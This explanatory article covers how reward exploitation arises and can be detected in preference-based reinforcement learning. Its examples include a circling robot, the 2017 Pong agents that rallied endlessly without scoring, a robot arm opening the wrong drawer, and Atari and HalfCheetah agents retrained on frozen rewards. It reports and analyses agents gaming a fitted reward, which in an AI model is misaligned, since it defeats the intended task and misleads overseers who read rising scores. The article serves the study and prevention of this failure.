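# Detecting agents that exploit a reward fitted to human preferences

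## How a reward is fitted to preferences, and what it means to exploit it

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, on tasks that people can judge but cannot easily score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a physics simulator, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that it collects more reward. This works well when a game supplies a score, but much less well for a task like scrambling an egg, because nobody knows how to compute how good a scramble is from a robot's sensor readings. In the preference-based method, people compare short recordings of the agent's behaviour, and a neural network turns their answers into a reward.

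In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to modern deep learning. With 700 comparisons per task, their simulated robots nearly matched robots trained on the real reward. With 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task that had no ready-made reward formula. As Liu, Shi and Sun describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers of language models have since adopted the same method under that name. They use written responses in place of recordings.

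The network's output, called the fitted reward, is only an estimate of the true reward, which measures what people actually want. An agent trained on the fitted reward may learn the intended task, or it may learn some other behaviour whose fitted reward is too high. These outcomes are hard to tell apart because of how the fitting works.

### The training loop

Training begins with a policy that acts more or less at random. From there it repeats four steps:

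1. The agent acts under its current policy while the software records it. One recorded run is a rollout.
2. The software cuts short clips from the rollouts and shows a person two at a time. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or declares them incomparable, and the software discards incomparable pairs. Each recorded answer is a preference label.
3. An optimiser adjusts the reward network until its outputs, summed over each clip, agree with the labels as well as possible.
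4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy so that it collects more of the fitted reward. The changed policy then produces new behaviour, and so new clips.

Christiano and colleagues ran these processes in parallel. Their clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to make a comparison. They requested comparisons throughout training, though less often later on. Collecting comparisons of the agent's current behaviour throughout training is called online labelling. If labelling stops but training continues, the agent trains on a frozen reward.

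### From labels to numbers

The link between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise contests. Write R(A) for the fitted reward summed over clip A. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Suppose the rewards in clip A sum to 2 and those in clip B sum to 1. The formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, that a person prefers clip A. Sums of 102 and 101 also give 73%, since the formula depends only on the difference. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

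Fitting means choosing the network's parameters so that these probabilities match the answers people gave. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss,

loss = − Σ [ μ(A) ln P(A over B) + μ(B) ln P(B over A) ]

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs, μ is 1 for the preferred clip and 0 for the other, and a tie gives each clip one half. If the person chose the clip that sums to 2, the pair adds −ln 0.73, about 0.31, to the loss. If the person chose the other clip, it adds about 1.31. Confident mistakes cost the most, so one slip by a labeller on an obvious pair could distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. That assumption lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%.

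Because only differences enter the formula, labels cannot determine the zero point of the fitted reward. More generally, Liu and colleagues state that comparisons can identify only the aspects of a reward that change the difference between the items compared. In practice researchers rescale the output, as Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did every 100,000 agent steps in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. A fitted reward of 5 is therefore high or low only relative to the rewards the same network gives other behaviour.

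Researchers often fit an ensemble of several networks instead of one. Christiano and colleagues usually fitted three, each on a random resample of the labels, and averaged their normalised outputs. Averaging reduces the effect of any single network's quirks. Where the networks disagree about clips, the labels leave the answer open, so Christiano and colleagues sent those clips to people first. In some of their tasks, however, this did worse than choosing clips at random.

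### What an operator can see

A rollout's return is its total reward, though many definitions also discount later rewards. That gives three possible measures of an agent, and the person running the training does not have all of them.

The fitted return is the fitted reward summed over a rollout. The network calculates it for every rollout with almost no compute, and it is usually the curve the operator watches.

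The true return is the same sum taken over the true reward. In real use nobody can compute it, which is why preference labels are needed. Researchers work around this by choosing tasks with a known score, hiding the score from the agent and checking it afterwards. They often also replace the human labeller with a synthetic one, a program that uses the true reward to answer the comparisons.

People can judge an agent's rollouts by watching them and deciding whether the agent fulfils the task, but this takes time. It also requires more judgement than a preference label, which only compares two clips of a second or two and doesn't show whether either belongs to a successful run. People can watch only a small sample, and they can be wrong. Still, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of qualitative check is the only one available where no reward function exists, which is where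 their method would be of practical use.

### A fitted reward that is right on every label

A fitted reward can pass every test on its labels and still mislead an agent. In a small example, a robot has to run down a track, and the true reward is its progress p, the share of the track it covers. The network also receives the robot's speed v, scaled so that steady running in a straight line gives v = p. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat a whole run as one clip.

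Every clip that people compared shows straight running, so v equals p in each one, with a value between 0 and 1. The fitted reward is 0.5p + 0.5v, which equals p on these clips and ranks every pair correctly. It would also rank new clips of straight running correctly. If the labellers make no mistakes, its held-out accuracy, the share of unseen labels that it predicts, is 100%.

Then the agent finds that it can sprint in a tight circle, with v = 10 and p = 0. The fitted reward for circling is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, while the best straight run earns 1. An agent that maximises the fitted reward will therefore circle, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% probability that a person would prefer the circling to the best straight run.

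The fitting worked correctly, but the labels could not determine both weights. In every labelled pair, the difference in speed equals the difference in progress, so the labels constrain the sum of the two weights but not how it is divided between them. All the rewards below agree on every clip of straight running and have the same loss and accuracy.

| Fitted reward | Perfect run (p = 1, v = 1) | Circling (p = 0, v = 10) |
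|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5p + 0.5v | 1 | 5 |
| v | 1 | 10 |
| 2p − v | 1 | −10 |

The even split results from a common precaution against fitting noise, a penalty on the squares of a network's weights. In linear regression, such a penalty divides a coefficient equally among identical predictors, as *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* explains in a quite different setting. This is a problem for ensembles, which expose an error only when their members err differently. Three linear fits with this penalty, each on its own resample of straight runs, would all divide the weight evenly and all give circling a high reward. Without the penalty, and from different random starting weights, they would give circling different rewards, because training on these labels never shifts weight between speed and progress.

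Distribution shift is the gap between the behaviour on which the reward was fitted and the behaviour the agent later produces. It does more harm here than in most of machine learning because training pushes the agent towards whatever the fitted reward rates highest, and behaviour can rate very high because the fitted reward is wrong about it. In the example, the average error is zero on the labelled clips but 5 at the behaviour the agent settles on. This is why Liu and colleagues hold that held-out accuracy cannot by itself guarantee good results. Experiments with simulated robots have also produced accurate rewards and failed tasks together.

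New labels would quickly repair the example, but only once somebody has compared a clip of circling with another clip. To rank a perfect run above circling, the reward must weight progress more than nine times as heavily as speed.

Real networks do rely on stand-ins of this kind. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward networks on Atari games and blurred parts of the screen to see which parts affected the output. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the output depended most consistently on the score display, whose pixels change when the player earns a point. In Breakout, where the display updates one step late, the network relied on the ball. They fitted these networks directly to the games' rewards, without preference labels, so the stand-in did not come from human error. For language models, *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based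 Reward Learning* (2025) lists verbosity and an agreeable tone among the features that correlate with people's choices and that a model can exploit.

### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, is behaviour that raises the fitted reward while the agent fails at the intended task or does worse at it. Circling is a clear example. A faulty reward does not count as exploitation unless the agent behaves this way.

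An agent can behave well in one environment even if its learned reward is wrong. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward network for a small grid world in which an agent was supposed to reach a goal square. The network had in effect learned to give reward whenever no goal was visible, which is the case when the agent is standing on the goal. Agents trained on this reward did about as well as agents trained on the true one, even after a second goal was added. But Michaud and colleagues note that if the grid had contained an object that deleted all goals, the agent would have headed straight for it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler example with three states. A user prefers A to B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A when it can, but when A is out of reach it goes to C instead of B.

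Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition in this area. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J is the expected return under each function. In the paper's example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms but is rewarded only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns more reward than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though cleaning two rooms is better. If the robot is rewarded for both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. The paper's main theorem is that, if policies may include any degree of randomness, two reward functions can avoid being hackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same expected return.

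Nearly every fitted reward is hackable, so establishing that a particular one is hackable is of little help to someone monitoring a training run. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that a hackable reward can still produce either a beneficial or a harmful policy. Exploitation is also not inevitable. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which agents trained on deliberately imperfect rewards exploited them in five of nine settings.

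A usable definition of reward hacking needs a threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets it at the true return of a base policy, which is some existing way of doing the task, and defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy with the result that the true return is below this threshold. In its traffic example, self-driving cars that maximise average speed block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps stand still. The true reward is lower than under ordinary human driving.

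The choice of baseline matters in less extreme cases. Suppose the robot weaves down the track with p = 0.5 and v = 3. It earns 1.75, more than a perfect run. It has improved if the baseline is a clumsy starting policy at p = 0.2, but got worse if the baseline is its own earlier policy at p = 0.9. Any claim about the onset of exploitation, the training step at which it becomes established, therefore depends on a stated criterion.

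Strange behaviour is a poor criterion for detecting exploitation, because a brilliant solution can look as peculiar as a loophole. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) cites a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour.

### Failures that resemble exploitation

Even if the operator watches some rollouts and the robot is plainly not running down the track, it may not be exploiting the reward. Gleave and colleagues point out that someone who judges a reward by the agent trained on it cannot tell a bad reward from a failure to optimise a good one. Ibarz and colleagues listed four possible causes when their agents scored badly: the network fails to fit the labels, the agent fails to maximise the fitted reward, the labeller makes mistakes, or the labeller wants something other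 than what the game rewards.

The most ordinary explanation is that the agent has not learned the task yet, as when it has p = v = 0.1 and earns 0.1. Even with a correct reward, training can stall because of bad settings or because rewards come too rarely, which is part of what Leike and colleagues call the reward-result gap. An operator who has a recording of the task done properly can check for this by scoring the recording with the fitted reward. If the recording scores far above the agent's own runs, the agent has failed to collect reward that was available. If the agent scores far above the recording, as it does by circling, the operator has more reason to suspect the reward, though the agent may also have found a better way to do the task.

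Wrong labels are harder to tell from exploitation. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulated teachers with human-like faults, including one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Two leading algorithms coped fairly well when the labels were correct but often did poorly when some were wrong. Labellers can also err consistently. Ibarz and colleagues' annotators tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, and this produced "reward pits", in which the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, Christiano and colleagues' labellers rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the resulting agent beat a comparable one trained on the game's own score.

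If people judging behaviour on the running track mistake speed for effort and vote for fast circling, the agent will circle, with a high fitted return and a true return of zero. Exploitation produces the same pattern of returns, but here the agent is doing what people voted for. Having the same people compare clips of the agent's current behaviour can distinguish the two cases. If they agree with the fitted reward, the fault is in the labels, but if they reject the circling, the agent has moved beyond what the labels covered.

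Weak exploration is the last problem that can be mistaken for reward exploitation. The agent never tries the behaviour that would earn reward, so it has nothing to reinforce. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, Atari games known for this difficulty, Ibarz and colleagues saw no progress from preference labels alone, but recordings of an expert playing helped greatly. Unlike a slow learner, an agent stuck in this way may not improve with more training. Weak exploration also damages the fitted reward. Lee and colleagues note that an agent acting at random produces clips so alike that a teacher can convey little by comparing them. The resulting reward has gaps, which a policy that explores more may find later.

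### Why a rising fitted return settles so little

Slow learning and weak exploration usually leave the fitted return low or flat, so the operator at least knows that something is wrong. During exploitation the fitted return keeps rising, so the operator gets no such warning. For example, in one training run on the track, the robot improves steadily from p = v = 0 to p = v = 1, and the fitted return rises from 0 to 1. In another, the robot reaches p = v = 0.6 and then learns to circle. The fitted return rises from 0 to 0.6 and then to 5, while the true return rises to 0.6 and then drops to 0. Skalse and colleagues describe this pattern as recurring in experiments and note that the collapse can be sudden.

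The operator sees a rising curve in both cases. The value of 5 would expose the second run if the operator knew that no run could exceed 1 without exploiting the reward. But the scale of a fitted reward is arbitrary and can shift with rescaling during training, and in a real task nobody knows that limit. A sudden jump is also ambiguous, since agents sometimes make abrupt, genuine progress. Because the training algorithm is designed to increase the fitted return, a rising curve shows that the algorithm is working but is only weak evidence that the robot is getting down the track.

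## Pong: a reward fitted only to early behaviour

Christiano and colleagues came across an early, clear case of exploitation while testing which parts of their method mattered. When they collected all the preference labels at the start of training, some agents in the Atari game Pong learned to keep the ball in play indefinitely without scoring. Human error cannot explain this result, because a synthetic labeller answered the comparisons using the game's real reward.

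### The 2017 experiments

The experiments covered eight robotics tasks in a physics simulator, such as making a four-legged figure run, and seven Atari games. In most tasks, the labellers were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description. Each robotics task used 700 human comparisons and each Atari game 5,500, which took people between 30 minutes and five hours. Separate runs used synthetic labellers instead.

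Christiano and colleagues also removed clues that could have revealed the task. They blacked out the score display in every game, which blocked the shortcut that Michaud and colleagues later found in Seaquest. They also withheld the signals that mark the end of a life or a game.

Pong was one of the games where agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the real score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on synthetic labels improved a lot but never caught up, and in Qbert the agent trained on human labels didn't get past the first level. The results with human labels come from a single run per task, while those with synthetic labels average five runs in robotics and three in Atari.

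To find out which components mattered, Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time. In one ablation, they collected every label at the beginning of training, and the agent then trained on the resulting reward with no further corrections. The robotics version used 700 synthetic labels. The Atari version is apparently the ablation that the appendix calls "pretraining", which used 5,000; the other Atari ablations used 5,500.

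Fitting the reward only to early behaviour did poorly. In Pong it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to an extremely long rally that repeated the same sequence of events. A shortage of labels can't be the reason, since 3,300 were enough when spread over training. The paper says only that this failure occurred "sometimes", and three runs per game are too few to estimate a rate.

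### How the reward came to leave out scoring

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player wins a point when the ball gets past the opponent. The first side to reach 21 points wins. A player that moves at random loses nearly every point, so clips of its play mostly show a lost point or nothing important. A reward network can learn from these clips that losing a point is bad. But the clips show few won points, so the labels hardly constrain the reward the network predicts for winning one.

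Suppose the fitted reward is −1 for a lost point, 0 for an uneventful return of the ball and s for a won point. The agent can play safe, or it can try an aggressive shot that wins the point 70% of the time and loses it 30% of the time. The expected fitted reward of the aggressive shot is

0.7s − 0.3

Under the true reward, s is 1 and the shot is worth 0.4, so the agent should attack. If the network has learned nothing about scoring, s is 0 and the shot is worth −0.3, so the agent does better to return the ball safely for ever. The same holds for any s below 3/7 (about 0.43). A fitted reward can therefore discourage attacking by undervaluing winning, even if it doesn't treat winning as bad.

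These numbers are invented, but the paper's explanation has the same form. As the agent learns, it encounters different situations. A reward fitted to the early ones captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can produce bizarre behaviour.

A reward for hitting the ball may have made rallying even more attractive. In *learning from human preferences*, an independent reproduction that Matthew Rahtz published as open code, the fitted reward for Pong seemed to include a small bonus whenever the agent hit the ball, although the synthetic labels reflected only points. Rahtz suggested that such a bonus could make training easier, which is plausible because an agent can hit the ball long before it learns to win a point. But if nobody corrects the reward, the agent receives the bonus for as long as the rally lasts. It is unknown whether the 2017 agents followed such a bonus.

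The rally also shows that an agent can exploit the fitted reward without its true return falling. A random player loses a game by about 21 points, a player that rallies forever stays near zero, and a strong player wins by up to 21. The rallying agent's true return therefore rises above the untrained policy's, then levels off near zero. This still counts as exploitation because the agent fails at the intended task of winning, and because agents that received labels throughout training did much better.

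### Why the start of training is risky

Even before it has seen any labels, a reward network gives every state some reward, and those values depend on its random starting weights. Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted these values on small grids where an agent had to reach the far corner. The rewards peaked in arbitrary places that changed with the random seed, and the agent did significantly better when a peak happened to lie near the goal. To reduce this effect, they let the agent explore for 15 episodes and then, before asking for any labels, trained the network to give the same reward to every state the agent had visited. This made results more consistent across seeds, though they averaged only three runs and tested grids no larger than 15 by 15.

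The first labels improve on this only for behaviour shown in the clips. Lee and colleagues noted that clips of random behaviour are too similar to be very informative. The reward for skilled play therefore stays almost arbitrary.

Labelling the agent's new behaviour should correct this, but people can label only what the agent does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a grid world in which a robot should visit tomato plants but also wrongly gets reward for standing at a sprinkler. With one of the methods the paper compares, the robot headed only for the sprinkler after one round of training. New feedback therefore changed the reward only in that part of the grid, the robot never explored the tomatoes in the top half, and its performance didn't improve. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, report that preference-based methods often settle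 too early on policies that capture a narrow part of what people prefer. They instead train a varied population of agents, so that people have clearly different behaviours to compare.

The same could happen in Pong. If labelling resumed once the agent had begun to rally, ties would still help, because a tie between a clip with a hit and a clip without one pushes the bonus for hitting towards zero. But if the agent never scored, no clip would show a won point, and s would stay as uncertain as before. So the best time to correct the reward is while the agent still wins points occasionally.

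The policy network can also suffer lasting damage. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. In one experiment, too much training on the first interactions ruined all later learning. In another, an affected agent collected data that was good enough to learn from, but it could no longer learn from that data itself. The paper concerns reinforcement learning in general, so it doesn't show that this happened in Pong, but it makes it plausible that correcting a bad early reward may come too late for the agent to recover.

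### The precautions Christiano and colleagues took

In the standard version of their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy and trained the reward network on them for 200 epochs (passes through the data) before the agent began to learn. They wanted to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" from an untrained reward network. In the robotics experiments, they took 25% of all comparisons (175 of 700) from an untrained policy.

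Pretraining addresses the problem of an arbitrary reward, but it can't supply information missing from the first clips. The agents in the ablation had ten times as many early labels as the standard version and still ended up with a partial reward.

The other precaution was to keep labelling, at a falling rate. In Atari, the rate after T frames of training was roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

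The labelling rate is half its starting value after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. In a run of 50 million frames, this schedule collects roughly 30% of the labels in the first tenth and about a quarter in the second half. Christiano and colleagues described this as a balance between having a good reward from the start and adapting it as the agent reaches new situations. They also trained the Atari reward network on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new behaviour carried enough weight. Once 3,500 labels had arrived, none of the 500 from the untrained policy remained in use.

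The exact schedule probably matters less than continuing to collect labels. Lee and colleagues compared constant, falling and rising labelling rates with the same total number of labels, and found no big gain from changing the rate in most of their environments. Rahtz used a constant rate and still trained a working Pong agent. Neither tested collecting all the labels at the start.

Another option is to make the behaviour that people see first more varied. PEBBLE, one of the algorithms that Lee and colleagues benchmarked, does this by first training the agent, without any task reward, to visit as wide a range of states as it can. In Pong, the first comparisons might then include a few points that the agent won, though Lee and colleagues tested walking and object-handling robots, not Atari games.

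### What someone watching early rollouts could have seen

At first, a viewer would have seen the agent progress from missing the ball to returning a few shots, and then to playing longer rallies. An agent that will eventually win goes through the same stages, because it has to reach the ball before it can aim it. Long rallies are good evidence that an agent has learned to defend, but they don't show whether it will go on to attack.

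A viewer can spot the failure by watching whether the agent ever tries to score and whether it succeeds. In a healthy run, the agent loses fewer points and wins more, whereas in the failed run it stops losing points but still wins none. The viewer can count points won and lost without access to the game's score by noting which paddle the ball gets past.

An agent that wins no points while still losing most of them may just be early in its training. Once it hardly ever misses, a lack of wins is much more suspicious, because an agent that varied its shots would get some past the opponent by luck. A repeated cycle of identical shots is another warning sign, because the agent has stopped trying anything else. Neither sign proves that the reward is at fault, since weak exploration could leave an agent in the same loop even if the reward valued winning correctly.

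Scoring a recording of good play would distinguish between these explanations. An operator could play a few points by hand and check whether the fitted reward is higher for a won point than for an ordinary return. Christiano and colleagues did not report such a test, but it would have taken little extra effort, since they already asked contractors to play each game for five minutes before labelling.

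Labellers would have struggled to notice the problem from the clips alone. An Atari clip lasted 1.7 seconds, and the instructions told people to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there. Two clips from the middle of a rally would rightly be a tie, so a person could give hundreds of correct answers without learning that the agent hadn't scored for several minutes. Rahtz's program opens a second window that plays the agent's last full episode, so the labeller can follow how its overall behaviour changes.

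Pong is easy to inspect this way because anyone can see who won a point. In other tasks, even a full video can mislead, as when a robot hand only seemed to grasp an object.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

More recent robotics experiments measured how soon exploitation appears, and again it grew alongside real progress. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It counted successes, cases where the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, and other failures.

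The robot trained on a frozen reward called Robometer, which scores a video against a written instruction. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) fitted it to more than a million recordings, using estimates of progress and software-generated comparisons. For example, the software ranked expert runs above failed ones, and ordinary clips above partly rewound versions of the same clips. Robometer is therefore related to the 2017 rewards, but it was not fitted to people's judgements of this robot.

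At the start, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of its attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. After 40 rounds of training on Robometer, its success rate had risen by 10.2 percentage points and its wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. On a real robot arm, policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy.

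In a related experiment, Luo and colleagues tested the policy after every ten rounds. Both successes and wrong-drawer failures had already risen by the first test. That policy had already trained on learned rewards, including Robometer, so the result doesn't show what happens when a policy first trains on one. All the drawer policies had also learned from demonstrations, whereas the Pong agents started from scratch.

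The explanation applies to Pong as well. Many training methods reward the agent for a high score but penalise it for moving far from its initial policy. The best policy under that trade-off gives each possible rollout a new probability:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Here r is the rollout's fitted reward, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. When β is large, a type of behaviour becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all initial rollouts, even if successful rollouts score higher.

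In the drawer task, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all attempts. The other failures, in which the robot mostly achieved little, therefore averaged about 0.18. If every attempt earned its group's average and β were 1, the formula would raise successes from 17% to 23% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 18%, while the other failures would become less common. Similarly, for returning the ball to become more common in Pong, it would only have to score better than the untrained agent's usual misses.

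Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that an operator can run before training. The operator records attempts by the initial policy, labels each by outcome and compares the average fitted reward for each outcome. In tasks like this one, where a wrong-object attempt can replace any other kind of attempt, the operator compares the average for wrong-object attempts with the average for all attempts. The studies used between 120 and 512 recordings, and a person can label them by watching videos if no simulator is available. The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. In a block-stacking task with three arrangements, the check correctly identified the only one in which the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube. That mistake rose from 20% to 69% of attempts.

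The check predicts whether a failure will grow, but not when it will become dominant. *SimHack* (2026) found that a policy that exploits its reward more often before training can still take longer to reach the point where exploitation dominates. The operator also has to know which failure to look for, and the initial policy has to produce it often enough to measure. The drawer robot opened the wrong drawer in about one attempt in seven before training. But an untrained Pong agent can barely return the ball, so its recordings would contain no long rallies to score.

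## Atari and HalfCheetah: training a new agent on a frozen reward

An operator can test a fitted reward for faults without knowing which ones to look for. After the original agent finishes training, the operator freezes the reward and trains a new agent on it from random weights. If the new agent learns the task, the reward contains enough information to teach that task. If it learns something else, the reward may have a fault that wasn't visible in the original agent's good behaviour.

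A fault in the final reward can go unnoticed in the original agent because that agent never trained on the final reward alone. It trained on a series of rewards, each refitted with labels of its behaviour at the time, and the final one only had to be accurate for its latest behaviour. On the running track, the original robot may run straight only because it never tried circling. A new robot explores differently and may find the loophole.

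Ibarz and colleagues applied this test to Atari games in a short part of a 2018 paper. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues made it the main subject of *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They call it a relearning failure when the new agent earns a low true return.

### The Atari experiment

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine games for 50 million agent steps each, where one step covers four frames. They chose three of the games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because an agent rarely finds a reward in them by chance. In most versions of the experiment, the agent began by imitating recordings of an expert player.

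The labeller was usually synthetic and compared pairs of 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. The largest schedule had 6,800 labels, with 500 at the start and 6,300 spread over the rest of training. A person working at the paper's rate of 750 labels an hour would need about nine hours to provide them. The clips covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience.

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward network from the best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent from scratch. The new agent didn't do significantly better in any game than agents whose labelling had continued, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. This was despite the apparent advantage of having a finished reward from its first step, when the original agent had started with a rough one.

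For those three games, Ibarz and colleagues plotted the new agent's average fitted return and average game score during training. The fitted return rose sharply while the game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues reprinted one of these plots as their example of an agent exploiting a learned reward.

The plots rule out most explanations for a bad score. The agent's return under the fitted reward rose, so slow learning and weak exploration weren't the cause. In most of these experiments, the labels came from the game's own score, so human labellers' preferences can't explain the result there. The remaining explanation is that the agent was good at maximising a faulty reward.

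The experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens, because it tested one frozen reward per game and each plot shows a single training run. But the failures are more informative because the reward came from the best run, so they can't be attributed to an unlucky round of reward learning.

### Why the rewards had looked sound

Ibarz and colleagues also compared the fitted rewards directly with the true ones. They split a successfully trained agent's play into stretches of 25 or 1,000 steps and plotted each stretch's fitted reward against the points scored in it. A perfect fitted reward would put all the dots on a straight line. The line could have any upward slope and any intercept, because labels don't determine the scale or zero point of a fitted reward.

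With synthetic labels, the dots lay reasonably close to a line in most games, and closer over 1,000 steps than over 25. Leike and colleagues, who reprinted the 1,000-step plots, classed the reward as well aligned in Hero and poorly aligned in Breakout. But the new agent exploited the reward in Hero, and Ibarz and colleagues reported no such collapse in Breakout. So even when the plot showed a well-aligned reward, that reward could still fail to train a new agent.

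One reason is that the plots used the original agent's own play, so they tested the reward on the kind of behaviour its labels had covered. The new agent could behave differently. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, identify this kind of distribution shift as the main reason a reward that is accurate on its training data can still produce a poor policy.

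The other reason is that a label records which of two clips is better but not which moment made it better, so the network may spread the reward for an event over the steps around it. Ibarz and colleagues note that an agent can exploit this imprecise timing in some games.

As an invented example, suppose that going through a door scores 10 points, and that the fitted reward gives 2 on each of the five steps leading up to it. An agent that goes through the door once in 1,000 steps collects a fitted reward of 10, which matches its score. Another agent repeatedly steps into the rewarded area and back out. Over 1,000 steps, it collects 2 on every second step, for a total of 1,000, and scores nothing. A fitted reward can therefore be accurate over long stretches of normal play and still contain a loophole.

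Preference labels also convey little about the size of a reward. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a clip worth 10 points gets the same label against a clip worth 11 as against one worth 100. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, many pairs contained no points and were labeled as ties, which left the network with even less to learn from.

### Traps that came from human labels

The rewards fitted to human labels had different faults. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by letting the ball go past and getting an easy hit after the restart. The annotators also made ordinary mistakes in 5% to 10% of their labels, which had little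 effect in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

The "reward pits" that resulted when annotators rewarded promising exploration may be partly due to the short clips. A 1.7-second clip can show an agent setting off the right way, but not that it has already done so many times. Each label may therefore have been sensible by itself, even though the reward fitted to all of them encouraged the agent to start again and again.

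These agents received labels throughout their training, and those labels had created the pits. More labels from the same people, judging the same short clips, would probably have kept the pits in place. Showing the annotators longer stretches of play might have helped more.

### How continued labelling limited exploitation

Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the fitted reward only when labelling had stopped. While labelling continued, the game score sometimes dropped as the fitted return rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but these drops were temporary.

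The correction works because the labeller sees clips of what the agent is doing now. Once the agent uses a loophole often enough, clips of it appear in the comparisons, and the labeller prefers the other clips. Refitting the reward on these comparisons lowers the reward for using the loophole, so the agent has less incentive to repeat it.

How quickly new labels correct the reward depends on the labelling schedule. Training ran in 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, and the reward changed only between rounds. The paper's formula implies roughly 50 new comparisons per round at the start and about five at the end. If an agent late in training spends a fifth of its time on a loophole, about two of the ten clips in those five comparisons will show it. The new labels join nearly 6,800 older ones, and the reward network trains on random samples from the whole set, so a correction could easily take several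 rounds. That may be why the scores dropped for a while before recovering. Human annotators responded even more slowly, since they labelled clips only about every 12 rounds, or 1.2 million steps.

This delay is harmless in an Atari game. But Leike and colleagues point out that feedback comes only after the agent has acted, which is too late if a robot has already injured somebody. New labels can also fail to correct a bad habit, as with the robot that kept returning to the sprinkler.

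### HalfCheetah: a better agent and a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues looked for conditions that make relearning failures more likely. Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that is meant to run forward. The true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for strong motor commands.

A synthetic labeller made 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread evenly over 50 rounds. McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the agent trained in total, and therefore between rounds. For each training length, they ran the whole reward-learning process ten times and trained five new agents on each frozen reward, or 50 new agents per training length. The new agents used the same learning algorithm and settings as the originals.

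| | Short training | Long training |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent's total steps | 1 million | 8 million |
| Steps per labelling round | 20,000 | 160,000 |
| Comparisons | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Original agent's true return | lower | higher |
| Retrained agents' true return | higher | lower |

An operator who judged the reward by the original agent would therefore have preferred the version that was worse at training new ones.

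McKinney and colleagues suspect that the labels had become too concentrated on good behaviour. Most labelled clips from the long run they examined showed fast, successful running, while those from the short run covered the whole range from poor to good.

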